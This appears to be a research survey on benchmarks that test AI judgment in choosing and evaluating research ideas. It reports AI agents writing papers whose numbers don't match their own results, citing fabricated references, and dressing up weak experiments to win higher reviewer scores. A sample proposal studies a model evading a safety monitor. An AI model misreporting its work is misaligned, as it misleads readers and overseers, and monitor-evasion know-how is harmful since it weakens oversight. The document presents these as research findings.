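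Published papers show what researchers chose to do, and using them requires no ratings. *IdeaTaste*, released in November 2026, gives AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and has them write proposals. It compares these with papers that researchers in the area published between January and August 2026. The benchmark covers four areas, six language models and more than 90,000 proposals.

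One comparison concerns reading. It measures how far a proposal's list of citations overlaps with the list in the most similar human paper. The other concerns ideas. A language model summarises each document in five parts (type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan) and checks which parts of a human paper agree with at least one similar proposal. Agreement on some parts means more than agreement on others, so each part has a weight:

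weight = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper on that part)

In machine learning systems, 42.6% of human papers share a motivation with another human paper, but only 4.0% share an approach. The weights are therefore about 1.2 for motivation and 4.6 for approach, so a proposal that matches a human paper's approach counts almost four times as much as one that matches its motivation.

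Even human researchers score low, because they seldom duplicate one another. In the field of machine learning systems, for example, the 2026 papers cover 13.6% of one another's ideas by this measure. *IdeaTaste* treats such figures as the human level. On average, the AI agents reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas.

The agents' proposals were closer to the human papers in the problems they addressed than in their methods. One human paper was about language models that contain many specialised components, called experts, and use only a few for each word. Fetching an expert that isn't in fast memory takes time, so the paper's method trains the model to reuse recent ones. One AI proposal for the same problem was to predict which experts would be needed and fetch them early, without changing the model. Another AI proposal matched the human approach. The first proposal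 counts as a miss, although fetching experts early is a sensible way to reduce waiting.

Some of the shortfall comes from how the comparison was set up. A researcher writing in July 2026 could respond to papers and models from that spring, but the agents' library included nothing after December. Most of the models were also small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the result may not hold for the strongest systems. The small number of proposals matters less. Each set had only 300, compared with up to 5,188 human papers, but matching levelled off well below the human level even in sets enlarged up to 17 times.

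Matching a paper that nobody cares about is no great achievement. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, therefore weights each match by the later success of the paper:

score = 0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if the paper appeared at a leading conference

HindSight gives an idea the score of the most successful later paper it matches, or 0 if it matches none. Jiang had Llama 3.3 write 200 ideas, half with a system that searched literature from before June 2023 and half with only a topic name, then compared them with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. The ideas from the literature search averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119, a ratio of 2.5. A language model judge gave the two sets almost the same overall rating, and among the ideas from the literature search, those it rated more novel tended to score lower on HindSight.

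The method is attractive, but these numbers are weak evidence of foresight. Llama 3.3's training data runs to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. That overlap makes leakage possible, though Jiang describes it as a safety margin. One of Jiang's reported successes is an idea that resembled IP-Adapter, a popular tool for controlling image generators. IP-Adapter came out in August 2023, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data.

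Citations also seem to affect scores less than you would expect from the formula. Any idea that resembled a paper at a leading conference scored at least 0.4, and the median idea from the literature search scored 0.403, so a typical score probably came almost entirely from the conference. The matching software mostly detects shared topics, so an idea could score well by being specific and belonging to a busy field. A model that starts from particular papers will write more specific ideas than one that starts from a topic name. The test included no human ideas, so it can't show how AI compares with researchers.

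### Choosing the next step

Researchers also need judgment to decide where to take a project that is already under way. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the goal and results of a recent machine learning paper and two possible next steps to choose between. One was the paper's own recommendation, and the other came from a similar paper. In one example, researchers had trained an AI agent to search biomedical papers. The choice was between giving it tools that scientists use, such as one for following citations, and letting experts approve or redirect its decisions. The paper's recommendation was to add the tools.

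Each model received all 80 pairs in both orders. The models chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, depending on the model, and the alternative both times in 15.0% to 36.2%. In the remaining pairs, the choice changed with the order. Random guessing would choose the authors' direction both times in 25% of pairs.

Trehan and Chopra treat the direction that a paper's authors propose under "future work" as one reasonable choice among several. In a pilot with ten human participants, only 61.1% of answers agreed with the authors' choice. The study therefore describes the models' preferences without ranking the models. Those preferences were fairly stable and partly shared. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently rejected the authors' choice, often for a direction that involved scaling up or generalising the work. These shared preferences could matter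 if many laboratories let similar models choose their next projects, even if each choice is defensible on its own.

The choice of next step has clearer consequences in a biology laboratory, where an experiment can use up weeks and scarce samples. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the private records of drug discovery and genomics projects. An agent reads what the laboratory knew at the time and commits to a next step, which the benchmark grades against 20 to 22 criteria drawn from the laboratory's actual decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so their difficulty was in working out which facts mattered.

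### Better designs than a leading scholar's, but not better questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) separated the quality of a question from the quality of the method for answering it. Their test, SnyderBench, is named after Jim Snyder, a prominent political economist who once supervised Hall. They showed 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, then asked each model 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. Some graders were PhD candidates in American politics and some were language models.

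The graders judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which study would teach us more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models typically proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states differ in many other ways. Nearly all new models from January 2026 onward won more often than they lost, because they had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected by a policy.

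Results for the questions were much weaker. According to a Chinese news report on the test (杨, 2026, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*), GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of comparisons on design, but none of OpenAI's models reached 50% on questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the only model whose questions clearly beat Snyder's.

The models' success on design needs the same caution as the early ratings of Si's proposals. Snyder had to find real data and make the study work, while a model can propose a clever natural experiment without discovering that the records are missing or that the rule it relies on had exceptions. Many of Snyder's papers are also decades old, and methods have improved since. Still, the graders applied the same standard to every model, so the 2026 models do write more convincing designs than GPT-4 did.

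The result on questions is harder to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a human asked it, but this does not easily explain the result of a blind comparison unless the graders could recognise the AI proposals. If the grades had been random, the models would have won about half the time, so the low scores of OpenAI's models suggest that the graders shared some preference for Snyder's questions. But because the graders agreed so little, a difference of a few points between two models is very weak evidence that one proposes better questions.

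### Does matching human choices penalise originality?

Tests such as IdeaTaste and HindSight judge ideas against what researchers actually did, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score zero. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and adds that an idea may fail to match only because nobody pursued it within 30 months.

*IdeaTaste* concludes that AI proposals without a human counterpart are weaker than the others rather than overlooked opportunities, which suggests that originality does not explain the low scores. Eleven reviewers rated the expected success of 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, on a scale from 0 to 100. AI proposals that matched a human paper scored 54, and those that matched nothing scored 47. Human papers scored about 70 in both cases.

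This evidence is useful, but familiarity might explain the difference between matched and unmatched proposals. A reviewer who has already seen a similar idea succeed in a 2026 paper has good reason to expect the matching proposal to succeed. Reviewers could also often tell which documents came from AI, labelling 86% of the proposals that way, and this may have lowered the scores of AI proposals in general. It can't explain the difference between matched and unmatched proposals, since reviewers suspected both equally often.

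Scientists favour familiar ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI hypotheses about a problem each scientist had addressed in a recent paper. The models had no access to the scientists' own hypotheses. When an AI hypothesis resembled theirs, scientists considered it less novel but more likely to be true, and they were more willing to adopt it. How likely a hypothesis seemed to be true affected their willingness to adopt it more than twice as much as how novel it seemed. Asking experts to check whether unmatched ideas are good therefore reintroduces some of the bias that the check was meant to detect.

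*IdeaTaste* shows that a model can match many human ideas and still write low-rated proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer in machine learning systems but received the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

The objection is a much weaker defence of the models' ideas in general, because those ideas are not especially unusual. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers, reconstructed the earlier work that each had built on, and asked nine models for a new idea based on the same work. They classified why each idea was worth pursuing. 12.1% of human ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. The instruction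 to look for gaps across several papers may have encouraged the models to do this. But Bao and colleagues also found that every model they tested was less likely than scientists to propose that an effect does not exist.

Larger projects show a similar pattern. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), the research was rigorous but less novel than human work. TasteVal's search for invented methods found none, although the human experts invented none either. There is little sign that originality explains the low average matching score, though a low score may hide an occasional original idea.

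The usual reply to the objection is that no better standard exists. Anthropic defends its test of safety proposals this way, saying that human judgment is the only available ground truth for the work that is hardest to verify. This is largely right before anyone has run an experiment. Ratings, citations and later papers all depend on what people think, and without them a test would have nothing to score against.

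But a benchmark can sometimes include the experiment. Researchers could take AI proposals that match later papers and others that don't, assign them at random to people or coding agents to carry out, and compare the results. This would show whether the unmatched ideas deserve their low scores, and it is affordable for projects the size of those in Si's follow-up. Researchers are unlikely to do this for ideas that need months on a large computing cluster. For those, agreement with experts may remain the only test available before a laboratory has to commit.

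## Can AI systems tell a good research proposal from a bad one?

Models can now write hundreds of research proposals, but a laboratory has the people and computers to pursue only a few. Researchers usually choose among proposals by reading and arguing about them before any work begins. Several teams have tested whether models can make these choices too, and their tests differ mainly in who or what decides the right answer.

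*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents the Anthropic benchmark mentioned earlier, which measures how often a model picks the proposal that an experienced AI safety researcher preferred.

### From 93 human proposals to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of automatic grading, with some human review, cut these to three per question, leaving 135 short proposals across 45 questions.

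One question was how to anticipate attacks that the designers of a safety test hadn't thought of. In response, one proposal compares two versions of a model trying to evade a monitoring system. One version is given only the system's written rules, while the other is also given transcripts of its own earlier sessions under the system. If the second version evades the monitor more often, the designers need to hide more from the model.

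Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question and gave each an overall score from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. The two pairs never discussed these proposals with each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's judgments against the other's. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

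Two proposals became a test pair if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the pair's ground-truth label. The proposals could come from different questions, since everyone used the same five-point scale. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, so a model's score depends heavily on whether it shares their taste.

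### What the researchers disagreed about

Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, the figure was 49%. Agreement improved only for judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about, where it rose from 59% to 68%. Averaging two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that pooling opinions did not.

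These figures come from roughly 60 comparisons, so they are quite uncertain. Discussion may also have changed which judgments people felt sure of without improving the judgments much. For example, a researcher who discovers a misreading may lower their confidence, and the filter then removes that judgment.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both had found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can clear up most of these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and ease of completion differently. Most of the rest fitted none of these categories.

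In one discussion between two researchers, one favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) leave detectable traces, because it seemed a simple and necessary first step. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. They understood each other's reasons but still disagreed at the end about how much novelty should count. An experiment can't settle that question, though it can eventually settle whether a technique works.

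### Why there are two figures for human agreement

Baig and colleagues give two estimates of agreement for the finished test, the 77% mentioned earlier and 83%, depending on how they simulated a second opinion.

In 74 of the 92 pairs, the proposals answer different questions, and often no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both. To get the 77% figure, Baig and colleagues randomly picked a score for each proposal from the researchers available and counted the higher-scoring proposal as the preferred one, so the two scores could come from different people. Suppose a strict researcher gives the better proposal a 3 and a generous one gives the weaker proposal a 4. The pair counts as a disagreement with the label, even though both researchers might have preferred the better proposal if they had read both.

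The 83% figure avoids this problem by using only pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals. But Baig and colleagues had such scores for only 50 of the 92 pairs, and those may be easier or harder than the rest. The 77% figure covers 85 pairs, because seven of the 92 ended in ties, and is probably a little low because it mixes strict and generous scorers. It also depends on which pairs were removed to meet the ten-appearance limit. Removing different pairs would have given anything from 70% to 82%.

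Both figures come from people who had discussed the proposals with a partner, which the models could not do. For confident judgments with a two-point gap on different questions, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 79% after. A researcher working alone might therefore do much worse than 77%.

### How the models scored

Each model read both proposals and the researchers' scoring guide, then estimated the probability that a particular researcher had scored one above the other. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals, with and without the original questions. Of the 19 models, Fable 5 did best at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. The average was 52%.

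With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, we would expect the best to score about 60%, so Fable 5's result is weak evidence of judgment on its own. Its improvement with extra thinking is more persuasive. Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model improved in both versions of the test.

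Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions when it could see the questions, compared with 76% for the researchers. It scored only 31% on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Despite instructions in the scoring guide not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, models' explanations relied mainly on this in 42% of same-question pairs, compared with 5% of the others. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. That is only about three pairs per model, but the explanations make it plausible that focusing on how well proposals answered the question lowered the models' scores.

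Fable 5's score of 69% suggests some real ability, although Fable 5 was the best model and the score is from the larger and easier part of the test. It fell to 61% when Baig and colleagues hid the questions. Opus 5's score also depended on its instructions. It was 51% when the model predicted a researcher's preference and 62% when it gave its own opinion, so the ranking of models on TASTE means very little.

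### Predicting which papers will gain citations

Mahajan and colleagues avoided expert ratings in TastyBench by using citations. They collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations, and kept 38 that proposed better training algorithms for tasks such as mathematics and coding. They ranked these papers by citation velocity:

citation velocity = dC/dt

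Here C is the total number of citations at time t. Mahajan and colleagues fitted a straight line to each paper's citation count over its first 15 months and used the slope as the velocity. A paper that steadily gained 45 citations in that time would have a velocity of 3 citations per month.

Mahajan and colleagues had a language model summarise each paper's core idea, leaving out the results. The model under test then compared the ideas two at a time, and the researchers turned its choices into a ranking using Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The model's score was the correlation between its ranking and the papers' ranking by citations.

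Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did badly, even when the instructions made citations the only criterion. Longer summaries barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it read the full introductions and methods sections, but those sections often discuss the results.

The models may have seen these papers in training, which makes their failure more surprising. But the test is harder than most real choices between projects because it excludes every paper with fewer than 20 citations, so it doesn't measure whether a model can spot hopeless ideas. No humans took the test, and Mahajan and colleagues conclude only that the models of late 2025 did not have superhuman taste.

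### Can the experiment test the hypothesis?

People should disagree less about whether an experiment can test its hypothesis than about whether it is worth doing. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise unsound proposals. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews and has reviewers score soundness separately. They kept papers whose reviewers agreed on either high or low soundness, then used a language model to extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. This gave 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

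One weak proposal claimed that the absolute value function would help neural networks generate images. The plan was to test this only on small pictures of handwritten digits and to judge the generated images by eye.

On average, 12 models approved 92% of the sound proposals, but also 74% of the weak ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong. The models approved only 20% of the weak proposals under these instructions, but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 proposals. Counting weak and sound proposals equally, the models were right 59% of the time with the normal instructions and 58% with the strict ones. The strict instructions made the models reject more proposals but didn't make them better at telling sound proposals from weak ones.

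The conference reviewers had seen the finished papers, so good results may have improved their opinion of the methods. To check this, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers rejected.

The published percentages imply that the experts agreed with the conference reviewers on 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. The experts were much stricter, rejecting 50 of the 119 proposals that the reviewers had considered sound. Good results may have swayed the reviewers, or the extracts may have left out details that made the plans convincing. With sound and unsound proposals again given equal weight, the experts matched the reviewers' verdicts 75% of the time, and the best model on the same proposals, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched them 69% of the time.

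### Recognising an old idea

A judge of proposals should also notice when an idea isn't new. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested six models on this. The novel ideas came from 154 highly rated ICLR papers whose reviewers had praised their originality and never disputed it. The study paired each with a less novel idea on a similar subject, either from a rejected paper whose reviewers had called it unoriginal or from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote its ideas in a single attempt, given only the research area.

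Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the AI ideas were less novel than the human ones. To check, they gave a computer science professor 30 pairs of one AI idea and one human idea, without revealing which was which. The strongest model judge had got 25 of these pairs wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time.

The models' verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. One version said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another just asked which idea was novel. On pairs with AI-generated ideas, switching from the first version to the second cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of pairs. (Ties counted as wrong, so a score below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.) On pairs of human ideas, the same switch lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only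 about 7 points but Claude Opus 4.6's by about 21. Developers who test AI judges only on published papers could therefore choose the wrong one for evaluating AI-generated ideas.

Giving the judges related papers helped some of them, by at most 16 points, but it also caused new mistakes. One judge correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, then dismissed it after reading separate papers about each concept.

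Other studies also found problems with how models judge novelty. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested models on 1,381 ideas that humans had scored for novelty from 1 to 5. The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4 and rarely identified the most or least novel ideas. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found that models rated AI-written research questions as highly novel when human experts did not.

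| Test | Source of the right answer | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | One confident researcher's preference | 92 pairs | Best model 60%, researchers about 77% |
| TastyBench | Speed of gaining citations | 38 papers | All models ranked the papers badly |
| SoundnessBench | Conference reviewers' soundness scores, with an expert check | 1,099 proposals | Models approved 74% of weak proposals |
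| Ai2's novelty study | Reviewers' comments on originality, or an assumption about AI ideas | 154 pairs in each of two sets | One change of wording altered over half of a model's verdicts |

### When a model disagrees with the experts

If a model rejects the proposal that a researcher preferred, it may be wrong, or its choice may match what other researchers prefer. In TASTE, most of the other researchers' comparisons agreed with the first researcher's preference on 63 pairs and disagreed with it on 16. On the remaining 13, the comparisons were evenly split or showed no clear preference. A model that chose the majority's preference on the 16 pairs with disagreement would be marked wrong.

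A simple calculation shows how much such disagreement could matter. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each researcher independently finds it with probability p. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two researchers agree 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 87% of the time. A judge who was always right would then score only 87%, and Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it found the right answer about 64% of the time. The real ceiling could be lower than 87%, because researchers with similar training may make the same mistakes, or higher, because the labels come from the researchers' most confident judgments.

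The calculation doesn't apply where there is no single right answer. Baig and colleagues asked five models to compare each pair of proposals separately on importance, novelty and ease of completion. The models' preferences correlated strongly with their own importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83). The researchers' preferences had little relation to the models' importance ratings (0.07 to 0.23) but followed the models' novelty ratings more closely (0.36 to 0.51). The models may be bad at recognising importance, or they may give it more weight than these researchers do. The researchers themselves disagreed about how much weight to give it.

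Even so, contested labels can't explain most of the models' errors. On the 63 pairs where other researchers supported the label, Fable 5 scored only 64% and Kimi K3 57%. If several experts independently prefer one proposal and a model prefers the other, the model is more likely to be wrong, though the experts could share a blind spot.

Some failures can be detected without expert labels. As Sternlicht and colleagues point out, if a model gives two different verdicts on the same pair, at least one must be wrong. In TASTE, swapping the order of the proposals changed one model's stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points. A laboratory can run this check on its own proposals before trusting a model to rank them.

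Researchers can also create test cases with a known right answer by damaging good proposals. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and gave them experiments that plainly didn't fit their hypotheses. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%, so it can recognise serious flaws, though it was much less sensitive to subtle ones. This method works well for testing judgments of soundness but not of importance, because nobody knows how to make a proposal slightly less important in a way all experts would accept.

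None of these checks can show that a model's judgment is better than the experts'. A model that scored 95% on TASTE might have excellent judgment, or it might have learned the habits of the two researchers who supplied most of the labels. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of past ratings, the models often relied on shortcuts such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Finding out whether the model or the experts were right would require carrying out the disputed proposals. Fable 5 disagreed with about 23 of the 63 labels that other researchers supported, so testing those pairs alone could take up to 46 four-month projects.

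## What do open-ended projects and work inside AI companies show?

An early mistake can spoil the rest of a research project. A researcher who drops a good idea in the first week might choose sensibly for months afterwards and still have nothing worth publishing. Most of the tests described so far can miss this problem because they grade one decision at a time or give the agent a score to improve. Evidence about whole projects is scarcer, and comes from a few expensive experiments and from data that AI companies publish about their own researchers.

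### The question behind an unpublished paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the research questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. The agent had six days to answer each question and write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the unpublished answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

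One question was how to describe and control a language model's personality. The other was how to build a detector that warns when new data differ from a model's training data. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had $3,000 in credits for running the language model, a separate GPU budget, its own computer and full web access. It could also start other agents to help and send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

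The personality paper scored 2 out of 6, a reject, and the detector paper scored 1, a strong reject.

The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost everything that broke. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, for instance, an agent traced the problem to a missing system directory. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted beforehand that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers had to step in only to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day (included in the six days) and ask for a more readable draft.

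The agents also had reasonable ideas. Both graders noticed that the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. One agent made a small discovery that interested the graders. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not.

The agents went wrong when they tested these ideas. Both began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tried it on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and dropped it when the result was disappointing. A small test can easily miss a real effect. For example, if a method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, a 40-question test will show only two more correct answers on average, which could just as well be luck. By repeating this mistake, the agents ended up with their weakest ideas. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours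 of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

The agents' own AI reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. When a reviewer questioned the basis of a result, the agents narrowed the claim and added caveats instead of running a different experiment, although they finished with more than half of their language model credits unspent.

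Some of the other failures have little to do with judgment. For example, both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the main problem was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on one view.

These results differ sharply from TasteVal's, where the same model, working alone, was about 80% as efficient as the best human experts. The most likely reason is that TasteVal gives the agent a score. If the agent drops a good idea too early, its score stays low, and it has a clear reason to try something else. In the shadow evaluation, the agent had to decide what would count as an answer, and a carefully worded negative result could pass for one. The standard was also higher, since an efficient but unoriginal solution does well on TasteVal but may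 not be worth publishing.

### How far the result can be trusted

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Such bias could explain a borderline rejection, but probably not scores of 1 and 2, especially since the AI reviewers found many of the same faults.

The scaffold is a more serious concern. In *Nature*'s news story *AI isn't ready to research itself* (2026), Cong Lu, who helped create the automated research system AI Scientist, argues that a scaffold with tighter controls would easily have solved some of the problems. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are probably not specific to OpenClaw or Claude. But Codex is also a general-purpose scaffold, so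 the repeat doesn't test Lu's claim. A scaffold with tighter controls could, for example, prevent an agent from abandoning a hypothesis before testing it on several large datasets. The agent might then write a better paper, but some of the judgment would have come from whoever wrote the rule.

The models are also no longer the best available. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 is almost three times as efficient as Opus 4.8, so a repeat with newer models might go better.

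Kapoor told *Nature* that the experiment left out research taste, in the sense of choosing which question to study. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that did choose their own questions. Two AI models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed five of the resulting papers and gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty and 2.6 and 2.0 for how widely the findings applied. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. By these marks, the agents tended to pick questions that they could answer correctly but that taught the reader little, though AI reviewers are often poor judges of AI-written papers.

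### Why AI reviewers overrate AI papers

Human peer review isn't a reliable alternative. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same set of papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. AI-written papers have passed peer review, including one from AI Scientist at a workshop in 2025. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes.

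*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of grading papers written by AI agents. In the project, called ResearchArena, three coding agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, from operating systems to computer vision, 117 in total. The agents chose the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers with very little guidance. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool that reads only the manuscript, first scored each paper from 0 to 10. The same three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers checked each paper by hand.

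| Agent | Manuscript only | With code and logs | Papers whose numbers don't match the results | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Working from the manuscripts alone, the Stanford tool gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 it gave to typical human submissions to ICLR. This is very weak evidence that Claude Code writes papers as well as people do, because the tool's scores barely distinguish good papers from bad ones. It gave an average of 5.59 to papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 to papers that ICLR had rejected, a gap of 0.25 points, while the conference's human reviewers had separated the same papers by 1.52 points. After inspecting the work, Zhang, Wang and colleagues concluded that none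 of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

A reviewer who sees only the manuscript can't tell whether the experiment happened as described. Some papers reported numbers that didn't match the agent's own results, and others left out parts of the planned experiment. Many tested an idea on one small dataset with one model, the same weakness that caused the papers in the shadow evaluation to fail. The Stanford tool gave higher scores for plausible framing and honest-sounding negative results, so an agent could raise its score by writing well about a weak experiment. Both agents in the shadow evaluation also used this tool. It was their only reviewer to recommend acceptance, and they gave its review too much weight.

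Access to the code may not explain the whole drop in scores, because the reviewers also changed. A cleaner test would have the same reviewers score each paper with and without the code. The manual checks don't depend on this comparison, though, and they support the lower scores.

Other work suggests that the problem is common. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites audits in which AI reviewers gave inflated scores to AI-written papers, rewarded confident but exaggerated claims and marked papers down for disclosing risks. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports that reviewers have given fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance, and that rewriting a paper more persuasively can change its score even when the content is the same.

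AI reviewers can still be useful when they have enough information. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers, which had access to the papers' code and to other literature, raised significant issues more often than even the best human reviewer of each paper, but they also made more factual mistakes. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), by the creators of AI Scientist, reports that their automated reviewer's feedback agrees with average expert opinion. But they tested it against conference decisions on existing papers, which is weak evidence that it can spot a fabricated result.

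The stern AI reviewer in the shadow evaluation may have had good judgment, or it may reject everything. We can't tell which from this experiment because both papers deserved rejection. The difference matters because an AI reviewer that reliably recognised good research could serve as a reward signal for training AI systems to do better research.

### A better next step than the researcher's?

AI companies can study judgment during real projects because they have records of their researchers working with agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, draws on sessions from January to March in which researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments where the researcher chose a direction that delayed the work before it got back on track. It then showed various Claude models the session up to that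 point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

Suppose a researcher blames a crash on faulty hardware and spends two hours moving the job to other machines, then finds that a damaged data file caused the crash. A model given the session up to the move might suggest checking the data first. The judge has information about the damaged file, so it would rate the model's suggestion above the researcher's decision.

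The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51% of cases. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was 64%. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

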